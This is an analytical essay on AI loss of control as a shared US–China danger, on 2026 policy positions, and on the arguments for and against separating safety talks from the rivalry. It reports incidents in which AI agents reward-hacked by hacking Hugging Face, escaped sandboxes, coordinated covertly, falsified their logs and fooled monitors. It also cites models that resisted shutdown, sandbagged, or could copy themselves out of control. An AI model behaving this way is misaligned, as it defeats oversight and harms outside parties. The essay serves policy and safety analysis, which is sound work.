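# Loss of control of AI as a shared US–China danger, and the problem that reducing it means restraining the technology they compete over

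## What losing control of AI means, and the two arguments about it

Losing control of AI means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. Many researchers and some officials regard this as a danger to both the United States and China, and conclude that the two governments should work together against it despite their other disputes. Others answer that serious protection would require slowing AI development, and that neither government will do this while it is racing the other to lead. The two countries matter most here because they build most of the world's advanced AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, American developers produced 64.5 percent of 2024's notable models and Chinese developers 24.2 percent.

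Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. These general-purpose systems write software and answer scientific questions. When connected to tools, they also work as agents that run programs, search the web and pass tasks to other agents. Building them takes an enormous amount of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI.

Developers train a model by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, but they cannot fully predict what it will learn. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. Sometimes the reward is a poor measure of what the developers want. In one experiment, training on human feedback made models better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly. A model can also learn the wrong lesson even when the feedback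 is correct. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that would have to occur together before people lost control of a misaligned AI system: the system can undermine human oversight, it tends to use that ability, and its setting gives it the access to do harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem first.

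They also disagree about when the term applies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), to which both American and Chinese scientists contributed, reserves it for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not require the loss to be irreversible. They propose a scale. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with a major effort, and a "strict" one is permanent, with extinction as the example.

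People often confuse two other dangers with loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person intends. A criminal who has a model attack a bank's computers is still in control of the model. A military accident is the failure of a system deployed for war, such as a targeting program that mistakes an airliner for a bomber. The operators cannot undo the strike, but they can still switch the program off. Governments have treated the military danger separately. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Yang, 2026, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*), but that agreement does not address a model that escapes from a company's test servers.

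Loss of control can overlap with deliberate misuse, since somebody could instruct a system to escape oversight. The term also has more than one meaning. Stix and colleagues found American defence documents that use "loss of control" for an adversary seizing a weapon. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the Chinese term has no settled definition for AI and can mean either a system departing from human will or people losing the ability to manage it.

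### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no open internet access. It left off the safeguards it puts on its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had no part in the test.

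The trouble had started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During training in May, an agent left a note in a shared file service. Other agents found such notes and began using the service as a message board, though OpenAI had meant them to work alone. Agents also discovered a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet. One internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what had caused it. Their repair happened to wipe the board, but agents had built another by 8 July.

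On 10 July an agent gathered login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Over the next three days agents combined these with previously unknown software flaws, took over servers at Hugging Face and copied a limited amount of private data. Other agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside investigators counted 1,200 agents on the message board, 70,000 messages, and 700 agents that joined the attack.

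Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. At that point neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. A security alert on 19 July set off an investigation that traced the attack to OpenAI's models a day later. OpenAI stopped the test runs, locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible (the numbers that make up the trained model), and paused some of its training.

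Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI at first reported that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, the two outside organisations that examined the agents' records, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also altered the logs of their own actions to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform the check they were trying to beat. METR and Redwood examined only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI asked them to cover, so the account of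 what happened before and after is OpenAI's own.

In September, Anthropic (2026), a rival American developer, published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, which their instructions had ruled out. Anthropic found that the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued the task. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

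All of these cases are at the bottom of Stix and colleagues' scale. The damage was small, and staff could stop the runs once they understood what was happening. No agent had to survive a determined effort by people to shut it down, as it would in a catastrophic loss of control. But the cases do show that the harmful tendency exists outside staged experiments, in systems capable of getting through real defences. They also leave the reassuring parts of the literature out of date. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks", but the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Bengio and colleagues published in July that current abilities were insufficient for a loss of control, but their statement grew out of a meeting in May. That judgement may still be right about catastrophic loss of control, but the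 margin is now smaller. In OpenAI's case, people regained control only after a week in which they did not know they had lost it.

### Where the two countries stand

The agents at Hugging Face came from American models, and American companies still hold the lead, though its size depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In the spring of 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind.

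Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of front-end coding, the work of building web pages and interfaces. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, though ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. CAISI notes that its figure for K3 is uncertain because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Still, hacking is the ability that mattered in July, and skill at web design is weak evidence of it.

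These numbers best support an American lead of roughly four to eight months, with near parity in some skills and a wider gap in others. They compare only released models. The agents that carried out the Hugging Face intrusion ran mostly on a model OpenAI never meant to release, so the true gap could be larger, or smaller if Chinese companies also hold models back.

Direct comparisons of compute are harder to find than test scores, and the nearest substitute is private investment. The United States spends 23 times as much private capital on AI as China does, according to Stanford University's AI Index as reported by The Next Web (2026), although in March the top American model led the best Chinese one by less than three percent on a popular ranking. Private investment leaves out state spending and pays for much besides chips, so the 23-to-1 ratio is not a measure of relative computing power.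 American export controls on advanced chips also favor the United States in compute.

Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter them. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The safeguards on K3 did not block requests for help with offensive hacking. The immediate problem is misuse, but people in every country may also be able to run models that match one country's most advanced systems within a year.

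### The two arguments

The argument for cooperation has three premises, the last of which its supporters do not always spell out:

1. A loss of control that begins in one country would harm the other.
2. Both governments can see this.
3. The two can reduce the danger together without either giving up ground in the rivalry.

It concludes that Washington and Beijing should practise insulation, which means keeping cooperation on AI safety apart from disputes over trade, chips and security.

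The counterargument needs only two:

4. Real protection against loss of control requires restraint, a deliberate limit on how fast or how far frontier AI is developed.
5. Restraint falls on contested capabilities, the AI abilities that each country wants for economic or military advantage over the other.

If both hold, a safety agreement is also an agreement about who leads, so the two governments cannot separate it from their rivalry. Their remaining option is linkage, making cooperation on one issue depend on concessions on another. A person can accept this conclusion and still believe that a runaway AI would hurt both countries and that both governments know it, because the dispute is over whether AI can be made safe without slowing its development.

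It is easiest to believe that harm would cross borders in the severe cases. Yang compares AI risk to a pathogen because models spread, while missiles stay under a chain of command. By September, Chinese models carried most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers in many countries get access to AI models. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to match the abilities its agents showed in July. But the July intrusion harmed one American company and a handful of accounts elsewhere, and Beijing might see a run of similar accidents as an American problem.

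*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, shortly before the two sides' September talks, argues that self-interest is enough for the governments to see the danger, even if they don't trust each other. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI failure that caused chaos across China would threaten its rule wherever the failure began.

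Bengio and colleagues make the best case that rivals can cooperate without giving up strategic advantage. They write that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned serves every party at "little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Their argument covers research but not holding back a model.

The 2026 incidents leave it unclear whether research and better engineering would be enough. Some fixes are cheap. OpenAI found that the ordinary safeguards of its public product could cut its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened had the test environments been isolated as intended. Yet Anthropic also found that one kind of monitor would have missed its worst case, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated.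 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence that its repairs worked, and reported significant cost and delay. The Center for American Progress favours talks and is a leading advocate of cooperation, but it already grants much of the fourth premise. It holds that control research lacks time, as more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had in effect argued in an open letter.

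The fifth is clearest in hacking, where any intelligence service would want the skill that let agents into Hugging Face. It also applies to automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. This could carry development beyond effective human oversight, and it could also widen whatever lead a country has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting trade-off between advancing a country's AI and adopting safety measures that might slow it, and adds that the trade-off is most severe when a government thinks others are not taking comparable measures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the American concern on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, his objection is only to the United States pausing alone, and he did not say what Washington would do if Beijing offered to stop as well.

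## Whether both governments see the danger as shared

People who call loss of control a shared danger may mean that the harm would reach both countries, that both governments believe it would, or that both governments care more about preventing it than about leading in AI. Only a government that puts prevention ahead of leading has a reason to hold back its own companies. The first claim is the easiest to establish, because it does not depend on what either government thinks.

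### How the harm would cross borders

A trained model is a set of files, so a system that got hold of its own files could copy them to rented or hijacked servers in several countries and keep running after its developer switched off the original. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert predictions, lists this among the ways an advanced system might escape. OpenAI could halt the agents behind the July intrusion by stopping its own test runs. If a system had spread this way, American authorities could clear the servers in the United States and Chinese authorities those in China, but a copy left running in either country could spread again.

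Attacks on infrastructure can cross borders because both countries run much of the same software. A flaw that lets an agent into an American network may exist in Chinese networks too. An agent can carry out such an attack without a hostile purpose. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guidance document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, describes agents that start on a legitimate task, overstep the rules and attack a computer system on their own initiative. The committee says a severe case could cause a large cyber incident without warning.

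Even a modest accident could become dangerous if a government misread it. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that officials may have little time to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and could retaliate for something nobody ordered. Hugging Face knew about a break-in for days before anyone traced it to OpenAI's tests. If the victim had been a Chinese power company during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing could have spent those days blaming the American military.

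The financial route has the least direct evidence, and the argument for it relies on ordinary financial crises. After American mortgage lending collapsed in 2008, Chinese exports fell sharply, though Chinese banks had made few of the bad loans. If an AI system corrupted payment records or set off a panic in American markets, the damage would reach China through the same trade and credit links. Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, adds that an agent trying to avoid shutdown might make itself essential to financial systems or power grids, so that turning it off would itself cause damage.

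Loss of control could also begin without an escape. Companies and armies might gradually hand decisions to AI systems because they fear falling behind a rival that has already done so. Amadori and colleagues report that experts think this especially likely in military settings. Only competitive pressure would cross the border in that case, but each country would still make the other's position worse by delegating more.

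Neither country can protect itself from the other's mistakes by being careful at home. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period American laboratories have a 4 percent chance of causing a severe loss of control and Chinese laboratories have a 2 percent chance. The chance of at least one is just under 6 percent. If China made its own laboratories perfectly safe, it would still face a 4 percent risk. If the United States did the same, it would still face 2 percent. The country whose laboratories cause less of the risk therefore gains less from its own caution.

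Good defences help against small incidents. Hugging Face stopped the July agents on its own systems. It then analysed the break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But those agents were trying to get a test score, not to survive a shutdown.

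The size of the harm also affects how fully the two countries share it. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, observe that both obviously want the human race to survive, but that their interests diverge over everything between the best and worst outcomes, where relative gains matter. An accident that shut down American cloud services for a month would disrupt Chinese exporters but also win customers for Chinese cloud companies.

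### What Chinese officials and scientists have put in writing

Chinese concern about uncontrolled AI predates the 2026 incidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, dates the first public worries among leading Chinese scientists to about 2020. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-authored a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can) and technical ways to control them.

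Three years later, Chinese and foreign scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of nongovernmental meetings. "Humanity again needs to coordinate to avert a catastrophe," they wrote in a joint statement, which proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. One, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, would rule out systems that substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Another would forbid systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. The signers spoke for themselves, so the statement is direct evidence of the Chinese scientists' views but only indirect evidence of their government's.

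Chinese state documents began to address loss of control in September 2024, when drafters working under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the first *AI Safety Governance Framework*. They wrote that they could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, published a year later, added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the countermeasures, under which people should keep the final say at critical stages and developers should build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to the state newspaper China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher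 at a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, wrote on the regulator's website that the framework's purpose includes the long-term survival of humanity.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026 and is the first to treat loss of control partly as something that has already begun. It cites models that refused a shutdown instruction and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script, models that hid their abilities once they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke into real outside systems to raise a test score. It names no company, but the last example matches the July intrusion. It also says that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether AI's development will outpace human foresight and control.

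These frameworks are not binding, but Sheehan and Singer give two reasons to think that version 2.0 was more than diplomacy. Officials released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later, and Chinese regulators had already turned parts of version 1.0 into technical standards, such as rules for labelling AI-generated content. Thorbecke (2026), in the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, takes the English text of version 3.0 as a sign that Beijing was addressing Western readers, but this is weak evidence because the two earlier versions also had official English translations. In May 2026 the regulator also issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour.

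In January, President Xi Jinping warned a study session of the Party's leadership that future technologies in general could get out of control. In July he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", and used the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*. According to Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He repeated the line about human control at the White House on 24 September, in public and, by China's account, in the private talks.

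Arcesati doubts that the speech shows worry about misalignment as safety researchers understand it. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, suggests that Chinese officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and are paying attention now that those models approach the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. The documents show that some Chinese officials and their advisers have understood the scenario since 2024 and that the leadership now thinks it worth raising in public, but not how likely any of them thinks it is.

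### The several Chinese meanings of the term

Chinese listeners can interpret Xi's talk of keeping AI under control in more than one way. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has pointed out that "loss of control" has many definitions in Chinese, and the Center for American Progress raised the same difficulty when it urged the two governments to agree on terms. The Tsinghua CISS glossary starts from the ordinary idea of control, which requires that a person be able to assess a thing accurately and correct it while it runs. On that reading, an operator who cannot tell what an agent is doing has already lost control, even if the agent does no harm.

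Official texts also use "loss of control" in narrower senses. Version 2.0 of the framework warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists could get it from an AI system, which is a form of misuse. The May guidelines list "operational loss of control" with data poisoning and software flaws among the things that can go wrong with an agent. In version 3.0 the term also covers a single robot malfunctioning in a fleet. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before Xi's July speech, gave human control a much wider meaning that includes people's judgement and power in an age of AI. Arcesati notes that when Chinese policy calls for "controllable" technology, it may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic suppliers.

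The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, causes similar trouble. As Sheehan and Singer explain, it also means security, so a Chinese text on AI safety may cover both runaway systems and censorship. Version 3.0 lists foreign export controls on chips among the safety risks of AI, so a Chinese official who brings up chips in a safety meeting may think they are relevant.

Differences in wording can also hide how close a danger is. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* is subtitled "Without looking like it". Thorbecke reports Qian's view that many in the West underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. American officials who searched Chinese papers for "recursive self-improvement" could therefore miss much of this work. Almost any of these meanings fits Xi's formula, "always under human control",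 so the phrase is easy to agree to but leaves open what the agreement would cover.

### Whose AI Beijing fears

The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party probably fears an American system more than a Chinese one. It reasons that the Party believes it has firm control over Chinese companies but cannot stop an American laboratory from releasing an unsafe model too quickly under pressure from competitors and investors.

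Some public statements from China fit the arithmetic above, in which Chinese laboratories cause less of the danger. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that the strongest American systems, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the computer networks behind China's essential services. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk Americans were debating, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up in order to "also feel the risks". If Xu is right, Chinese restraint would do little to reduce the danger.

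But Chen's warning can also be read as fear of American power rather than of lost control. An American model that finds flaws in Chinese power stations is dangerous to China even when it obeys its operators perfectly, and it may be more dangerous then. Brundage and Werner worried in 2025 that Beijing might come to see American AI leadership itself as a threat to the Party's rule, and respond by cutting corners on safety or even going to war. The United States cannot relieve this fear by making its models more controllable, and the fear gives Beijing a reason to develop its own AI faster.

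The Party also looks less confident in its own laboratories than it did. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a British government testing sandbox in August, according to The Straits Times. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Chinese regulators wrote the May guidelines for Chinese developers. The Center for American Progress is probably right about the direction of Beijing's worry, but it cites no Chinese document that compares the two risks, and the 2026 rules suggest that the regulators, at least, see a danger at home too.

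### What American officials have said

President Donald Trump has taken inconsistent positions on the danger. In January 2025 he spoke of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which Brundage and Werner took as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control. In September 2026 he called fears about AI a "hoax". Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’: Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump* that he also told the United Nations that month that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it. Hours before meeting Xi on 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail.

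According to China's account of the meeting, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so Beijing is the only source for the quotation. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. He had become more open to limits on AI but still considered the race important.

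The officials below him talk mostly about misuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the talks with China, said in August that the aim was to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other groups outside government control. Xiao's summary of the executive order and presidential memorandum that Trump issued in June emphasizes cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious users. The administration also forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models for weeks, and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress presents this as a government "mugged by reality". But the administration acted against Anthropic through export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreigners, so the episode is better evidence of concern about who gets the models than about what the models might do by themselves.

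The July intrusion had more effect elsewhere in American government. Some members of Congress are demanding hearings on it, and Congress has pressed the administration to publish its secret rules for releasing new models. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier AI models from January 2028. None of this commits Washington to a position in talks with Beijing, but it means Trump's remarks are a poor guide to what American officials as a whole believe.

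Wang (2026), writing in the American legal publication Lawfare, attributes the quiet of China's AI debate to state control rather than public consent. The lack of public alarm in China is therefore weak evidence that Chinese people feel safe.

### What each side would pay

Both governments have been fairly plain that developing AI comes first. TC260's drafters call innovation and development the "first priority" in the same paragraph that asks for rules on catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China weighs development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They add that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. According to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia called China "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies when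 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier AI development worldwide. In September Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

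Both governments want to win, but they may still care about avoiding disaster and simply think it unlikely. Suppose a government counts a catastrophic loss of control as a loss of 100 units and slowing down as a loss of 5, and an agreement with its rival to slow down would halve the chance of catastrophe. If officials put that chance at 20 percent, the agreement is worth 10 units and they should sign. If they put it at 2 percent, the agreement is worth 1 unit and they should refuse. The break-even point is 10 percent. Two governments could agree on how bad the outcome would be, and that it would strike them both, yet make opposite decisions because they estimate its probability differently.

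Expert estimates of the risk vary so widely that they give the two governments little help. The estimates that Amadori and colleagues collected for human extinction or a comparable disaster range from zero (Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta) to more than 95 percent (the safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given both 50 percent and 10 to 20 percent. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent includes deliberate misuse.

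Such numbers reflect different expectations of what advanced AI will do, which Amadori and colleagues sort into three doctrines. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect whoever first builds superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, to keep it under control and gain overwhelming power over all other countries. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect the same speed and power but think the builder will lose control, probably leading to human extinction or permanent subjection. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power between states or ending civilisation.

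These beliefs affect both how likely a government thinks catastrophe is and how much it thinks it would lose by slowing down. Someone who holds the extinction doctrine thinks catastrophe is likely and sees little to lose by slowing down, because the winner of the race would be destroyed with everyone else. Someone who holds the dominance doctrine sees letting a rival get ahead as itself close to a catastrophe. If the loss from slowing down rises from 5 units to 60, the agreement is not worth signing at any probability of disaster, since halving the chance of even a certain disaster saves only 50. A government that held the replacement doctrine would put the chance of disaster close to zero, so it would favour testing, circuit breakers and rules for agents but see no reason to slow frontier development.

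That last description is close to China's published policy, and CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "powerful but governable". Matt Sheehan's surveys of influential Chinese policy advisers are consistent with this. The advisers ranked the effect on employment sixth of seven AI risks in 2024 and near the top in 2026, according to his *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. Trump's remarks combine doctrines that are hard to reconcile. Calling extinction fears a hoax fits the replacement doctrine, while "whoever wins with AI wins" sounds more like dominance. These placements are loose because the paper sorts experts, not governments, and acknowledges that many experts hedge between doctrines.

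Amadori and colleagues conclude that this mixture of views is unstable, because a government that expects the winner to take everything will race, while one that sees AI as an ordinary technology will think special agreements unnecessary. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if the leaders on each side had held vastly different ideas of what the bomb could do. Amadori and colleagues want governments to start coordinating before anyone agrees on the odds, because the uncertainty may end only when it is too late to act. Two of the four co-authors work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

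The calculation above shows the difficulty with that advice. A government that puts the danger at 2 percent will not give up 5 units to halve it, however urgently others ask. It would still accept the same reduction if it had to give up less than 1 unit.

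## The case for separating AI safety talks from the rivalry

Supporters of separate talks would have the two governments discuss AI safety without either having to concede anything over chips, tariffs or Taiwan. They want cooperation to require so little that even a government that thinks the danger is remote will accept it.

The argument starts from self-interest. Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026) recall in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* that during the Cold War, American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technology for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Washington could do this without trusting Moscow, because Americans would be safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not launch a missile. In the same way, an American who regards China as an enemy benefits if Chinese laboratories become less likely to lose control of a model.

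The danger is also growing faster than the two governments are resolving their disputes. They held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and, as Xiao points out, did not hold another for more than two years. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start again, but officials had still not met when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The dispute over chip exports has no end in sight, and a government that waited for it to be settled before discussing safety might wait through several generations of models.

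Finally, a dispute over another issue can close a channel that both sides need. American diplomats complain in The Economist's *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* (2026) that China ended climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If officials treated an AI channel the same way, they would lose it in a Taiwan crisis, just when one government might need to ask the other whether an attack on its power grid was an accident. Separating the channel from other disputes would not guarantee that the other side answers. The Center for American Progress, which wants an "AI red phone", admits that such lines between the two countries have a mixed history.

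### Three versions of the argument

The Center for American Progress made the most ambitious proposal for the talks. It wanted the American side to open the September meeting with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face intrusion, let the Chinese ask questions, and then ask outright whether Beijing would consider ways of pacing AI development. Under its plan, both sides would avoid spending the time on export controls or on distillation, the copying of a stronger model by training on its outputs, which Washington accuses Chinese companies of doing. Besides the emergency line, the think tank proposed a regular working group that would include scientists and companies, an agreed definition of a serious threat, a commitment to publish alignment research, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The administration reportedly wanted AI companies to "police themselves" and share information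 about cyberattacks, which the think tank judged insufficient.

Even under this version, the talks would involve the rivalry, because pacing would slow the models that the two countries are competing over. A Chinese official could obey the rule against mentioning chips and still want to know where a slowdown would leave China. The Center for American Progress replies that neither government has to agree to a pause now, only to have options ready if human control begins to fail. That would commit both governments to little, but it postpones the question of where a slowdown would leave each of them.

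Knight and Singer avoid the question by leaving pacing out. They maintain that reducing risk need not slow innovation, because the two countries can share how they look for dangers without sharing what they find. American and Chinese experts could discuss how to design red-team experiments, which attack a model to expose its weaknesses, or how to use other models as attackers in place of people, without disclosing the attacks that work. They could also share methods, but not results, from laboratory studies that measure whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds faster than they could with published papers alone. They could compare content filters and limits on use, safeguards that sit outside the model. Knight and Singer rule out anything that requires access to a model's inner workings, since it could help a rival build better models.

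Americans have reason to care about Chinese safeguards. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models did. When testers used standard methods of getting around safety controls, the DeepSeek model gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time, compared with eight percent for comparable American models.

Those figures concern misuse, and so do most of the dangers Knight and Singer describe, such as one person engineering a pathogen. A filter can catch a dangerous request from a user, but investigating what a model has learned may require the access they rule out. The precedents they cite are also easier cases. Boeing and Airbus compete under shared safety standards, but they come from allied countries. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, Beijing punished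 him and brought its rules closer to international standards, but it gave up no military or economic advantage by doing so.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published in July by the Carnegie Endowment, expects the least from diplomacy. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each government makes its own models safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Each country makes the most important decisions internally. Talks help by spreading good methods, especially tests for dangerous abilities, and by letting each side see what the other is doing. If they can't see this, leaders will assume the other side has dropped all caution to win.

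Sheehan does not expect American officials to believe a Chinese assurance that Beijing is testing for some risk. But he thinks they can tell in conversation whether their Chinese counterparts have thought seriously about it, which is useful evidence of what those counterparts might do. He also wants Americans to learn from China's system of mandatory model registration and testing, which he says did not dramatically slow the country's AI industry. As a rough rule for what to share, he suggests that a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

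If shared methods cut each country's risk in the earlier illustration by a quarter, the combined risk would fall from just under 6 percent to about 4.5 percent without either government promising anything. But this works only for measures that each country would take on its own. A measure that a government would accept only if its rival did too, as Bessent implied of a pause, needs an agreement. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that his approach may not be enough.

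### What insulation takes in practice

Who attends the talks matters as much as the agenda. Knight and Singer say the Geneva meeting failed because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. They want a small, stable group "divorced from the ups and downs" of the wider relationship. It would include specialists close to government but outside it, such as those at Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Britain could act as a go-between when tensions rise.

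The 2026 talks began much less separated from the rivalry than that. Bessent, who led the American side, had suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In September, the month planned for the talks, the US government published a cybersecurity warning about Chinese distillation.

Supporters of insulation also oppose trading concessions for safety commitments. Sheehan writes that if Chinese officials will offer more safety only in exchange for looser chip controls, the Americans should walk away, because a government that adopts safety measures as a concession will do so half-heartedly. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, likewise rules out exchanging tariff truces or chip access for promises about AI. A government that had once received concessions for safety work would also have a motive to withhold further work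 until it received more.

Leaving chips out, however, requires Beijing to set aside its main complaint while Washington gives up little, since American export controls stay in force during the talks. It also fits poorly with Chinese diplomatic habits. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao 2026) explains that people in the West often think rules and openness can build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomacy more commonly treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. Xiao still favours narrow cooperation, such as notifying each other of AI accidents, but Xiao's September essay also asked both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. That request is modest, but it still makes the safety talks depend on trade policy, whereas under full insulation officials would meet even the morning after new sanctions.

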